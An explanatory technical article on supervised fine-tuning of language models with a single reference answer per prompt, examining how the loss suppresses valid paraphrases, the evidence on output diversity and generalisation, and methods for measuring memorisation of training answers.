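# Memorisation and generalisation when language models are fine-tuned on one reference answer per prompt

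## How fine-tuning on one answer per prompt works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that already predicts text well and train it further on written examples of the answers they want. Each example usually pairs a prompt with a single answer, and training raises the probability that the model will produce that exact answer. Most questions have many good answers, however, and critics argue that a model trained this way learns the wording of its examples but not what the answers were meant to do. Whether they are right depends on how fine-tuned models handle prompts that were not in their training data, and on which of two senses of "meant to do" is used.

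### From a pretrained model to one that answers

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model.

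A base model contains a good deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model might respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy as well. He also shows real outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with senators, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through SFT and then further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

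SFT supplies the habit. The prompt is the text a user hands to the model, and the reference answer is the written response that the training data pairs with it. One small example will serve throughout:

- Prompt: "A train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?"
- Reference answer: "It arrives at 15:45."

If the reference answer is "It arrives at 15:45.", then "The arrival time is 15:45." and "At 15:45." are equally good answers. "It arrives at 15:55." is wrong, although it differs from the reference by only one character and so resembles it far more closely than either valid alternative does.

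### Training toward the reference, token by token

The model receives the prompt and assigns a probability to each possible first token of the answer. If the reference answer begins with "It arrives", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "It" slightly more probable. The model then receives the prompt plus "It", and the procedure makes "arrives" slightly more probable. This continues to the end of the answer. The answer text before each prediction always comes from the reference, so even if the model would have opened with "At", the second prediction still starts from "It". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it means that during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model never continues from text it generated itself.

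The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define for one example as a sum over the tokens of the reference answer. Written out term by term, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

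Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the reference answer, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each term depends on the probability the model gives to one reference token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

For example, suppose the reference is five tokens, "It", "arrives", "at", "15:45" and the full stop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95. With natural logarithms, the penalties are about 1.61, 0.69, 0.11, 0.51 and 0.05, for a total of 2.97. More than half of that comes from "It", which a writer could have replaced without changing the answer. The time, which is the only part a traveller needs, contributes about a sixth. The formula treats every token the same way, whether it affects the content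 of the answer or only the wording.

Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but according to Lambert, the data and settings differ. Developers mask the prompt so that the model is trained to predict only the response, not the user's question. They also make smaller adjustments to the model at each step, typically by a factor of ten to a hundred, because it starts with good weights and the fine-tuning dataset is small.

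An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In a run of several epochs with one reference per prompt, the model is trained on each prompt several times, always toward the same answer. The number of epochs varies widely. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses 2 epochs, over about 2.2 million examples for the version that answers directly and 2.9 million for the version that reasons at length first. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained its larger models for 7 epochs on datasets of roughly 3,000 and 10,000 examples, and for 5 epochs on datasets of about 32,000 and 100,000. In an experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues went as high as 256 epochs on 200 examples. They updated the model after every example, so the number of updates equals epochs times examples, and 128 epochs on 400 examples takes as many updates as one epoch on 51,200. This makes it possible to vary repetition while holding the amount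 of training fixed.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran SFT for 16 epochs. The models were already overfitting after the first epoch, as measured by reference loss, the average cross-entropy on reference answers held out of training, but people still preferred the answers of models trained for longer. A model can get worse at predicting particular held-out answers while its own answers improve.

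### Reinforcement learning, the usual comparison

Much of the criticism of SFT comes from comparing it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model samples its own answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, the score came from a second model, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings of competing answers. Where a program can check the result, it can supply the score instead, as in the card-game experiments in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). On the train prompt, a program that checks only for the right time would give "At 15:45." and "It arrives at 15:45." the same reward, and "It arrives at 15:55." none. Lambert describes SFT as working on each token and RL from human feedback as working on the whole response. The two methods are usually combined. Chu and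 colleagues began their RL runs from a model that had already been through SFT, so they compared further SFT with RL after SFT.

### Why one answer is the convention

Using one answer per prompt is partly a way to save money. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and their SFT dataset covered some 13,000 prompts. A second answer to every prompt would have roughly doubled the writing. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProFit* that the annotation burden grows linearly with the number of references per prompt, and that difficult reasoning or mathematics often calls for expert annotators. References have also become longer, since many now include a chain of thought (CoT), which is intermediate reasoning written out before the final answer and can run to thousands of tokens.

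The use of one answer per prompt is also partly inherited. Lambert traces today's format to projects such as T5 and FLAN, which recast many existing language datasets as text in and text out so that one model could train on all of them. Many of those datasets were for classification tasks, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative, where there is one correct label and a second reference would only repeat it. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) call one response per prompt a "quiet convention" that suits classification but fits open-ended writing poorly. Ouyang and colleagues had already found in 2022 that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used OpenAI's models for, against about 57% for open-ended generation and brainstorming.

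The cost argument for using one reference answer per prompt has since weakened, because models now write many of the answers. Amin and colleagues observe that a good prompt may still need human writing, curation or a licence, while one more raw response to it can cost almost nothing. But a long chain of thought still needs filtering and checking, as Kopiczko and colleagues note, so a verified second reference is cheaper than before but not free. Using one answer per prompt remains the convention, even in work that tries to soften its effects. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes each demonstration as one of many valid continuations and lists several recent model families that still rely on SFT. It keeps the single demonstration but changes the target used in the loss.

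### Two senses of "intent"

The claim that SFT misses the intent of an answer can mean either of two things, and the literature uses "intent" for both. When Liu and colleagues write that diverse expressions "can convey the same intent", they are referring to the shared meaning of all correct wordings of an answer to one prompt. For the train prompt, the shared meaning is that the train arrives at 15:45. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that act on a user's intention, and they tested for this on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. That requires something that carries over from one prompt to the next. In the train example, it is the underlying rule, which is to add the duration to the departure time. For a train that leaves at 09:20 and also takes 95 minutes, the rule gives 10:55, while the shared meaning of the first answer doesn't help because 15:45 is now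 wrong.

A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A fine-tuned model might answer every such question with "It arrives at" and the right time, but give almost no probability to other valid wordings, such as "At 15:45." This model fails the first standard and meets the second. Another model might spread its probability evenly over all three valid wordings for the 14:10 train and avoid 15:55, but then answer 15:45 for the 09:20 train too. It has learned the meaning that the three wordings share, but not the rule. Evidence that SFT narrows a model's wording therefore does not by itself show that the model has failed to learn the rule. Testing that requires new prompts.

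Teaching the two also requires different data. The single pair of 14:10 and 15:45 fits several rules: always say 15:45, always add 95 minutes, or add whatever duration the prompt states. Adding "At 15:45." as a second reference rules out none of them. A well-chosen second prompt can rule some out. The 09:20 train eliminates the first rule but not the other two, because its journey also takes 95 minutes. Separating those requires a train with a different duration. Including the addition in the reference would also help, since it would show how the rule produces the answer.

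The pretraining data of almost any current base model includes clock arithmetic, so a correct answer of 10:55 may have little to do with the fine-tuning. A wrong answer may reflect a weak base model rather than the number of references it was trained on. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before SFT shows what the fine-tuning changed.

### Kinds of new prompt

"Generalisation" means correct performance on prompts absent from training, which can differ from the training data in several ways. The 09:20 train example is the mildest case, with the same question and new details. Most of the later evidence concerns four other kinds of difference.

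| Kind of new prompt | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "A 95-minute rail journey begins at 14:10. At what time does it end?" | 15:45 |
| Changed rule | "Clocks at the destination are one hour ahead. A train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes. What is the local time on arrival?" | 16:45 |
| Harder | "A train leaves at 22:50 and takes 95 minutes. After a 40-minute wait, a second train takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it arrive?" | 03:55 the next day |
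| Different subject | "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" | Carbon dioxide |

A reworded prompt tests whether the model depends on the phrasing of the question. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tests this with ten instructions that all ask whether a passage is relevant to a query, none of which matches a training instruction. Passing a rewording test alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule, because a model that had only stored "15:45" would pass the example in the table.

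An instruction variant is a prompt that poses the trained task under a changed rule or vocabulary, which the prompt states. A model can't solve it by repeating a stored answer, because the change makes that answer wrong. Chu and colleagues built two families of instruction variants. In their card game, the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. Their navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training, and "left" and "right" in the test.

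Researchers often call all of this out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different source or kind of task than the training data. Chu and colleagues use the term for the same card game with a new value for the king. Jing and colleagues use it for customer-service tasks in telecoms and banking after training on retail and airlines, and also for grade-school mathematics problems after training on a different set of mathematics problems. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a claim that SFT does or does not generalise "out of distribution" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prompt the test used.

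## How the loss treats other wordings of the same answer

Training on "It arrives at 15:45." makes that sentence more probable. Probabilities add up to one, so other sentences must become less probable, including "The arrival time is 15:45." and "At 15:45." A short calculation gives the size of each decrease.

### The gradient on each token's score

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability,

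$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If $r$ is the reference token, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p_r = -z_r + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss changes as the score rises, and training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient. The term $-z_r$ contributes $-1$ for the reference token and nothing for the rest. For every token $v$, the logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum, which is $p_v$. So the gradient is $p_r - 1$ for the reference token and $p_v$ for every other token.

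Suppose that at the start of the answer to the train prompt, the model gives "It" a probability of 0.20, "The" 0.50, "At" 0.25 and anything else 0.05. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after one step that moves each score by the size of its gradient, treating "anything else" as a single token. Real steps are far smaller and change the scores indirectly, by changing the model's parameters.

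| First token | Probability | Gradient | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It (reference) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.449 |
| The | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.306 |
| At | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.197 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.048 |

Every token except the reference loses score in proportion to the probability it already had, whether or not it could have begun a correct answer. Training therefore lowers the score of "The" the most, because the model gave it the highest probability. Its score falls ten times as much as the scores of all the tokens in the last row combined, which include openings that make no sense.

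The push weakens as "It" becomes more likely. The gradient for "It" is about −0.55 after the step in the table, and it reaches zero only when "It" has a probability of 1 and every alternative has a probability of 0.

Suppose the tokeniser splits the time into "15", a colon and "45", and that after "It arrives at 15:" the model gives "45" a probability of 0.9 and "55" a probability of 0.1. The gradient on "45" is −0.1, so the loss pushes eight times as hard toward an opening word that the writer could have swapped for another as it does toward the correct minutes.

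Training on this example directly lowers the probability of "The arrival time is 15:45." only at its first token. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each later token from the reference's preceding tokens, so training never shows it "The arrival time is" and never directly lowers the probability of "15:45" after those words. If a user typed those four words, the model might well finish the sentence correctly. Changes to shared parameters can still affect the probability of "15:45" there, but the formula doesn't give the direction of that effect.

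### From large gradients to lost reasoning

In *ProFit*, Liu and colleagues start from the same formula and argue that training toward one reference teaches wording at the expense of reasoning. Their first premise is that many wordings can share a meaning, which is hard to dispute for a sentence about a train. Their second is that the loss pushes down every token except the reference, including valid paraphrases, and the table shows this for a single training step. Their conclusion also assumes, less obviously, that low-probability tokens have the largest effect on the model's parameters and that these tokens are mostly replaceable wording.

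To support the claim about size, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gradient that one token produces:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell\|_2 \ge \gamma\,(1 - p_r)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that token, and the left-hand side is the size of its gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$. The positive constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly the scores respond to the parameters in the direction where they respond least. The proof first notes that the gradients on the scores form a vector whose length is at least the size of its reference entry, $1 - p_r$. The length is about 0.98 for "It", where the entry is 0.80, and about 0.14 for "45", where the entry is 0.10. Going from scores to parameters then multiplies the length by at least $\gamma$.

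This bound doesn't support the paper's claim that lower-probability tokens "inevitably" produce larger parameter gradients, because lower bounds don't determine which gradient is larger. If $\gamma$ is 1, the gradient is at least 0.8 for "It" and at least 0.1 for "45", and both bounds still hold if the gradient for "45" is 3. The bound also assumes that the parameters can move every token's score independently. That assumption fails when developers freeze the model's output layer, as they often do in fine-tuning methods that use fewer computing resources, because the vocabulary is much larger than the internal vector from which that layer computes the scores. The claim is still plausible as a tendency, since the gradients on the scores themselves are larger for unlikely tokens.

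Liu and colleagues support the remaining premise, that unlikely tokens are mostly replaceable, with an experiment. They gave Gemini-3-Pro, a large Google model, several reference answers to the same question and had it label each token as core (essential to the reasoning) or trivial (interchangeable style). They then measured the probability that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, gave to each token. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens had a long tail of low ones, although some were also highly predictable. A test of whether the two groups had the same distribution gave a p-value of $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

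That p-value is strong evidence of some difference, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, and with enough tokens even a slight difference would produce a p-value that low. A difference between the groups also doesn't show whether most low-probability tokens are core or trivial. For example, an answer set might have 90 core tokens and 10 trivial ones, with 5% of the core tokens and 30% of the trivial tokens below some threshold. Trivial tokens would then be six times as likely to fall below the threshold, but 60% of the tokens below it would be core.

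Liu and colleagues describe no check of the labels against human judgement. Both the judge and the model that supplied the probabilities were trained on large bodies of text, and if the judge tends to label surprising words as stylistic, some of the correlation comes from the labelling. A yes-or-no label for each token is also crude when several tokens together express a step of reasoning.

The more serious difficulty is that a token can be improbable either because the writer could have chosen another word or because the model doesn't know the answer. A model that is bad at clock arithmetic might give "45" a probability of 0.1. Its gradient would then be −0.9, among the largest in the sentence, and the model would need that large correction. Liu and colleagues found something similar. When they left more of the low-probability tokens out of the loss, accuracy fell on GPQA-Diamond, a set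 of expert-level science questions, and they suspect that rare names and terms were among the tokens dropped. They restrict the premise mainly to reasoning and mathematics, and cite theoretical work in which giving unlikely tokens less weight helps when a model already has strong prior knowledge. So the premise is most plausible for models that have little left to learn about the content.

### The same result for whole answers

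Rahman and Pokharel (2026), in *Rethinking Structured Generation*, prove a version of the suppression result for complete answers. They study tasks such as turning a request in ordinary language into a database query, where two queries with different structures can return the same result. They count an average of 1.8 valid outputs per request in Spider, a standard benchmark for this task. Their system generates a few candidate answers, scores each one and applies softmax to the scores. If the loss is minus the log probability of a single reference candidate, the gradient on any other candidate's score is that candidate's probability, which is positive, so training lowers the score of every alternative, whether or not it is valid.

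Suppose there are four candidate answers to the train question:

| Candidate | Probability | Gradient, one reference | Gradient, all valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives at 15:45. (reference) | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.075 |
| The arrival time is 15:45. | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.075 |
| At 15:45. | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| It arrives at 15:55. | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With one reference, training pushes "The arrival time is 15:45." down harder than the wrong time. The last column uses the loss that Rahman and Pokharel propose instead, minus the log of the total probability of all valid candidates. A valid candidate with probability $P$ then has gradient $P(1 - 1/Q)$, where $Q$ is that total, 0.8 here, so training pushes every valid answer up and only the wrong one down. But using this loss requires knowing which answers are valid. A program can check this for database queries by running them and comparing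 the results, but there is no such test for free-form prose.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a language model. In Rahman and Pokharel's system, a separate network scores each finished candidate separately. A language model builds its answers from tokens, and different answers share them. The wrong answer "It arrives at 15:55." opens exactly as the reference does. At the start of the example, "It" has probability 0.20 and "55" has 0.10, with a product of 0.020. After one step of the size used for the first-token table, "It" has risen to 0.449 and "55" has fallen only to 0.083, so the product is 0.037. The probability of the wrong answer has nearly doubled, while "The" has dropped from 0.50 to 0.31. In the early steps, then, resembling the reference can help an answer more than being right, although with further training the probability of "55", and therefore of the wrong answer, approaches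 zero.

### When the pushes cancel out

The calculation so far covers one prompt with one answer. The main objection to the suppression argument is that a training set contains many prompts, and the updates from different prompts can cancel out.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, derive the gradient for a target that spreads its probability over several tokens. For each token it is

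$$p_v - q_v$$

where $q_v$ is the token's probability in the target, or its share of the data at that point. With a single answer, $q_v$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for the rest, which gives back the original formula. But suppose that people who write answers about trains open with "It" 40% of the time, "The" 40% and "At" 20%. With the model's starting probabilities, the average gradients are −0.20 for "It", +0.10 for "The", +0.05 for "At" and +0.05 for anything else. Training still lowers "The", but the average push disappears once the model gives it a probability of 0.40. All three valid openings survive.

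This can happen even when each prompt has only one reference answer. A dataset might have 100 questions about different trains, with one answer each, where the openings vary in those proportions. Each answer that opens with "It" lowers the probability of "The", and each that opens with "The" raises it. As long as the model treats the 100 questions as alike when choosing an opening, its probabilities end up matching the writers' mix.

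The model may not keep giving every question the same mix of openings. At the 40/40/20 mix, the average loss on the first token is about 1.05, and the model can only lower it on the training set by learning which opening goes with which question, for instance that the 14:10 train takes "It" and the 09:20 train takes "The". These pairings follow no pattern, so the model has to memorise them, which a large model can do if it sees the same 100 examples repeatedly. For each training prompt, it then approaches the endpoint of the single-answer formula, with probability 1 on the reference and 0 on everything else. It may be just as confident about the opening for a train it has never seen, where the memorised pairings don't help.

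Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a run in *TMS* that follows this course. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the MATH dataset of competition problems. By step 1,000, the loss had fallen from 1.85 to 0.42 on training answers and from 1.88 to 0.44 on held-out answers. By step 5,000, the training loss had fallen to 0.04, but the held-out loss had risen to 0.98. Up to step 1,000 the model was getting closer to how solutions to such problems are generally written, and afterwards it lost some of that as it fitted the particular solutions in its training set. Khan and colleagues prefer to describe the shift as a growing mismatch between a changing model and fixed answers. They do accept the limit on the suppression argument. Under their proposition, one reference gives other valid answers no positive signal, but they add that fine-tuning need not always remove those answers.

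Alternatives can also disappear without any of this. If one person or one model wrote all the references and nearly always opened with "It", the data itself contains little variety. A model that matches that data perfectly will vary its wording less than the base model did, even after a single pass.

### What happens to diversity in practice

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt in two test sets, one with 100 story openings to continue and the other with 129 short questions and requests. They computed Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the responses share more words and phrases.

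| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after | Short prompts, before SFT | Short prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Repetition rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, often to two or three times its starting level. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories. It had already been through further training before the experiment, and it kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of continuing the story. Klypa and Cherednichenko found broadly the same pattern with UltraFeedback, another instruction dataset. They report that a fine-tuned Mistral-12B, prompted repeatedly for a funny joke, often gave nearly identical ones.

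Each model saw each example once, so repeated passes can't explain the fall in variety, but narrow data might. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the fall to the models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what they learned in pretraining. But they compare the fine-tuned models with the base models and not with the Alpaca answers, so a model that matched the variety of Alpaca's answers exactly could have produced the same table. Some of the lost variety also wasn't worth keeping. Base model responses that drift off the subject share few phrases with one another, and the judge model rated the base models' responses lower in every case.

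The sampling method, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, may also exaggerate the change in the underlying probabilities. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least 0.9 and discards the rest. If "It" reaches 0.9 on the train prompt, "The" will never appear in a sample, even though the model may still give it a probability of several percent.

Khan and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers a model gives when it attempts the same MATH problem many times. Entropy is zero if every attempt gives the same answer and grows as the attempts spread over more answers. It fell from 2.45 in the base model to 0.85 after SFT. They used the same samples for majority voting, which works on final answers, so the entropy most likely counts final answers rather than wordings. A MATH problem has one correct final answer, so a model that always found it would have zero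 entropy. The fall therefore partly reflects better accuracy, which rose from 48.1% to 62.4% on a single attempt.

Their comparison with RL is harder to dismiss. The RL model was about as accurate as the SFT model on one attempt, at 63.5%, but its entropy was 1.35. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 73.9% at least once, against 66.0% for the SFT model and 62.0% for the base model. The extra attempts raised the SFT model's score by less than 4 percentage points and the RL model's by more than 10, so SFT seems to have removed some useful variety in how the model approached problems. The SFT model's accuracy matches the figure for step 5,000 of the training run. If it is the same model, Khan and colleagues measured its diversity long after its fit to held-out answers had started to get worse.

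Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divide the model's rate by the rate in the population it should imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as that population's. Above 1 they are too repetitive, and below 1 they are too varied.

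Four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on three large opinion surveys. The prompt gave a demographic group, a question and the answer options, and the model had to pick one option. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Small amounts of data could first move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to 1, rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back.

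In a separate experiment with programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structural diversity of programs written by four models with that of programs people had submitted. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied, with ratios of model to human diversity ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios toward 1, reducing diversity for the Qwen models and increasing it for the Gemma models.

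These aren't strict tests of one answer per prompt, because several survey respondents can belong to the same group and answer the same question, and programming problems have many accepted solutions. The survey result still supports the objection. Skobelev and colleagues evaluated 18,270 combinations of question and group on the General Social Survey. With 3,000 training examples, at least 15,000 of those combinations had no training answer, yet the median ratio was already close to 1. The models must therefore have learned the right amount of variety from other prompts.

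Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the excess cross-entropy, which is how far the average loss per answer is above the lowest any model could achieve. If the excess is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1. This is reassuring for a survey answer that consists of one choice, but much less so for long text, because the excess adds up over tokens. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens. The bound is then also 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

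According to the same analysis, the errors that limited data causes can make a model either too repetitive or too varied. Variation from one fitted model to the next adds repetition. Suppose people use two wordings equally often, so that two random answers match half the time. One fine-tuned model might use them 60/40 and another, trained on a different sample, 40/60. The proportions are right on average, but two random answers from either model match 52% of the time. But fitted models can also be wrong on average, and if they lean toward wordings that people rarely use, this can outweigh the added repetition and leave them too varied. In simulations with synthetic languages, Skobelev and colleagues found models that were too varied after training on very little data, as well as many that were too repetitive.

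The three sets of results are compatible. A model can become more repetitive than its base version while moving toward the variety of its training data, if that data is less varied than the base model's output. Klypa and Cherednichenko show the increase in repetition for phrasing, and Skobelev and colleagues show the movement toward the training data's variety for survey choices and program structure. Both effects still need to be measured on ordinary instruction data with one answer per prompt, to distinguish faithful imitation of uniform answers from a real loss of valid ones.

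### Narrower wording and the underlying rule

A model that repeats itself can still answer new prompts correctly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, entropy fell by about two thirds while accuracy on MATH rose by 14 percentage points. The models that Klypa and Cherednichenko trained repeated more phrases and scored higher for quality.

The argument that suppressing paraphrases keeps a model from learning the rule depends on interference between the two. Liu and colleagues propose that the large gradients from replaceable wording overwhelm the smaller ones from the tokens that carry the reasoning. This could happen, because the same parameters serve both. But their bound concerns the size of a gradient, not its direction, and a large change in a direction that the reasoning doesn't depend on would not harm it. To test this, researchers could score models on the times they give for new trains,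 regardless of wording, and check whether the model trained always to open with "It" makes more mistakes than one that still uses "The" and "At".

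## What counts as memorising a training answer

A model has memorised a training answer if its output depends on having seen that particular example. Suppose a fine-tuned model is asked when a 95-minute journey that starts at 14:10 will end, and it answers "It arrives at 15:45.", exactly as in its training data. It may have stored the sentence, or it may have added 95 minutes to 14:10 and used a common phrasing. The output alone can't establish which, so researchers need to compare it with something else, such as answers held out of training, the output of a model that never saw the example, or the same model's answer to a slightly different question.

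### Reproducing the text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a widely used definition. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model outputs $s$ when given $p$. The model must use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. For a fine-tuned model, $p$ can be the prompt and $s$ the reference answer.

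Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so under this test a reference is either extractable or not. In the earlier example, the base model would start with "The" rather than "It", so the reference isn't extractable. One training step made "It" more probable than "The". If every later token of the reference is the most probable one at its position, the reference is now extractable, although its total probability has risen only from about 5% to about 12%. Some later versions of the test use that total probability instead of a yes-or-no result.

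Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages from the Pile, a large public training set, and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, completed 40% of the passages. This is far above the rate for the whole dataset because the sample deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, still completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, which a model can predict without any memory of the Pile.

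Short answers are much easier to match by luck or competence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. Predictability alone would therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. The reference answer about the train is even shorter. It has seven tokens, three of them for the time, and the prompt contains everything needed to work it out.

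Cooper and colleagues propose a test that takes this into account. Someone studying the train example could hold out $N$ similar questions whose references came from the same writer, and compute the probability that the model gives to each reference. The test statistic for the training answer is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out answers scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If three of 99 held-out answers score at least as high as "It arrives at 15:45.", the result is 0.04. An answer the model had never seen would get a value that low at most 4% of the time, provided that the held-out questions are comparable. If the model has learned both the writer's style and the arithmetic, dozens of held-out answers will score as high. In that case, the sentence's probability is not evidence for or against memorisation.

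The probability needed to show memorisation depends heavily on the text. For 50-token passages in books, Cooper and colleagues calculated thresholds between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$ for Llama 3.1 70B. A passage with a probability of $10^{-20}$ could therefore be evidence of memorisation, even though the model would almost never produce it. A probability of 0.9 might not be evidence of memorisation if the answer is short and predictable.

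Extraction can also miss memorised text if the prompt lacks the right context. The largest GPT-Neo-family model that Carlini and colleagues tested reproduced 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) extends the test by placing a relevant document, an irrelevant one or nothing before the same prefix, to see whether a model recalls the text in any context or only in some.

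### Partial matches

Exact matching also fails when a model changes a single word. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) instead scores the share of tokens in the model's continuation that match the original at the same position. On the train question, the wrong answer "It arrives at 15:55." matches six of the seven reference tokens and scores 0.86. The correct answer "The arrival time is 15:45." scores 0 because none of its tokens match in position.

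Slack and Al Moubayed, in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), use n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens). They measure the share of 4-, 5- and 6-token runs that the output has in common with the reference, wherever those runs occur. The seven-token reference contains nine such runs. "It arrives at 15:55." shares three of them, and "The arrival time is 15:45." shares only the run containing the time and the full stop. So this score also puts the wrong answer closer to the training example than a correct paraphrase. It detects copied wording well but gives little evidence of whether the model has learned what the answer means.

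Researchers can also compare the output with the entire training set, which finds copying that a comparison with one reference misses. For passages that occurred about 100 times in the Pile, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, while 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data. But an output can share a phrase with the training data without having taken it from any particular example. If 40 of 100 references about trains open with "It arrives at", a correct answer about a new train will share that phrase with all 40, and removing any one of them from the training set would make almost no difference to the answer.

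### Loss on seen and unseen answers

Models usually give their training answers a lower loss than comparable answers they haven't seen. The difference measures memorisation across a dataset. This gap appeared late in Khan and colleagues' MATH run.

Membership inference applies the same idea to single examples. Someone with access to the model tries to work out whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest method is to guess yes when the loss is low, but easy text has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common remedy, comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's.

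Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training answer "It arrives at 15:45." from 2.97 to 0.30, a fall of 2.67. Over the same training, the loss on a held-out answer for the 09:20 train, "It arrives at 10:55.", falls from 3.10 to 0.90, a fall of 2.20. Most of the improvement on the training answer therefore also appears on the held-out one. Only the remaining 0.47 is evidence that the first answer was in the training set, and with a single pair even that could be chance.

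Membership inference often fails on large pretrained models, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), and apparent successes often arise because the training texts and the unseen texts come from different distributions. It works much better on fine-tuned models, which are trained on a small dataset, often for several epochs.

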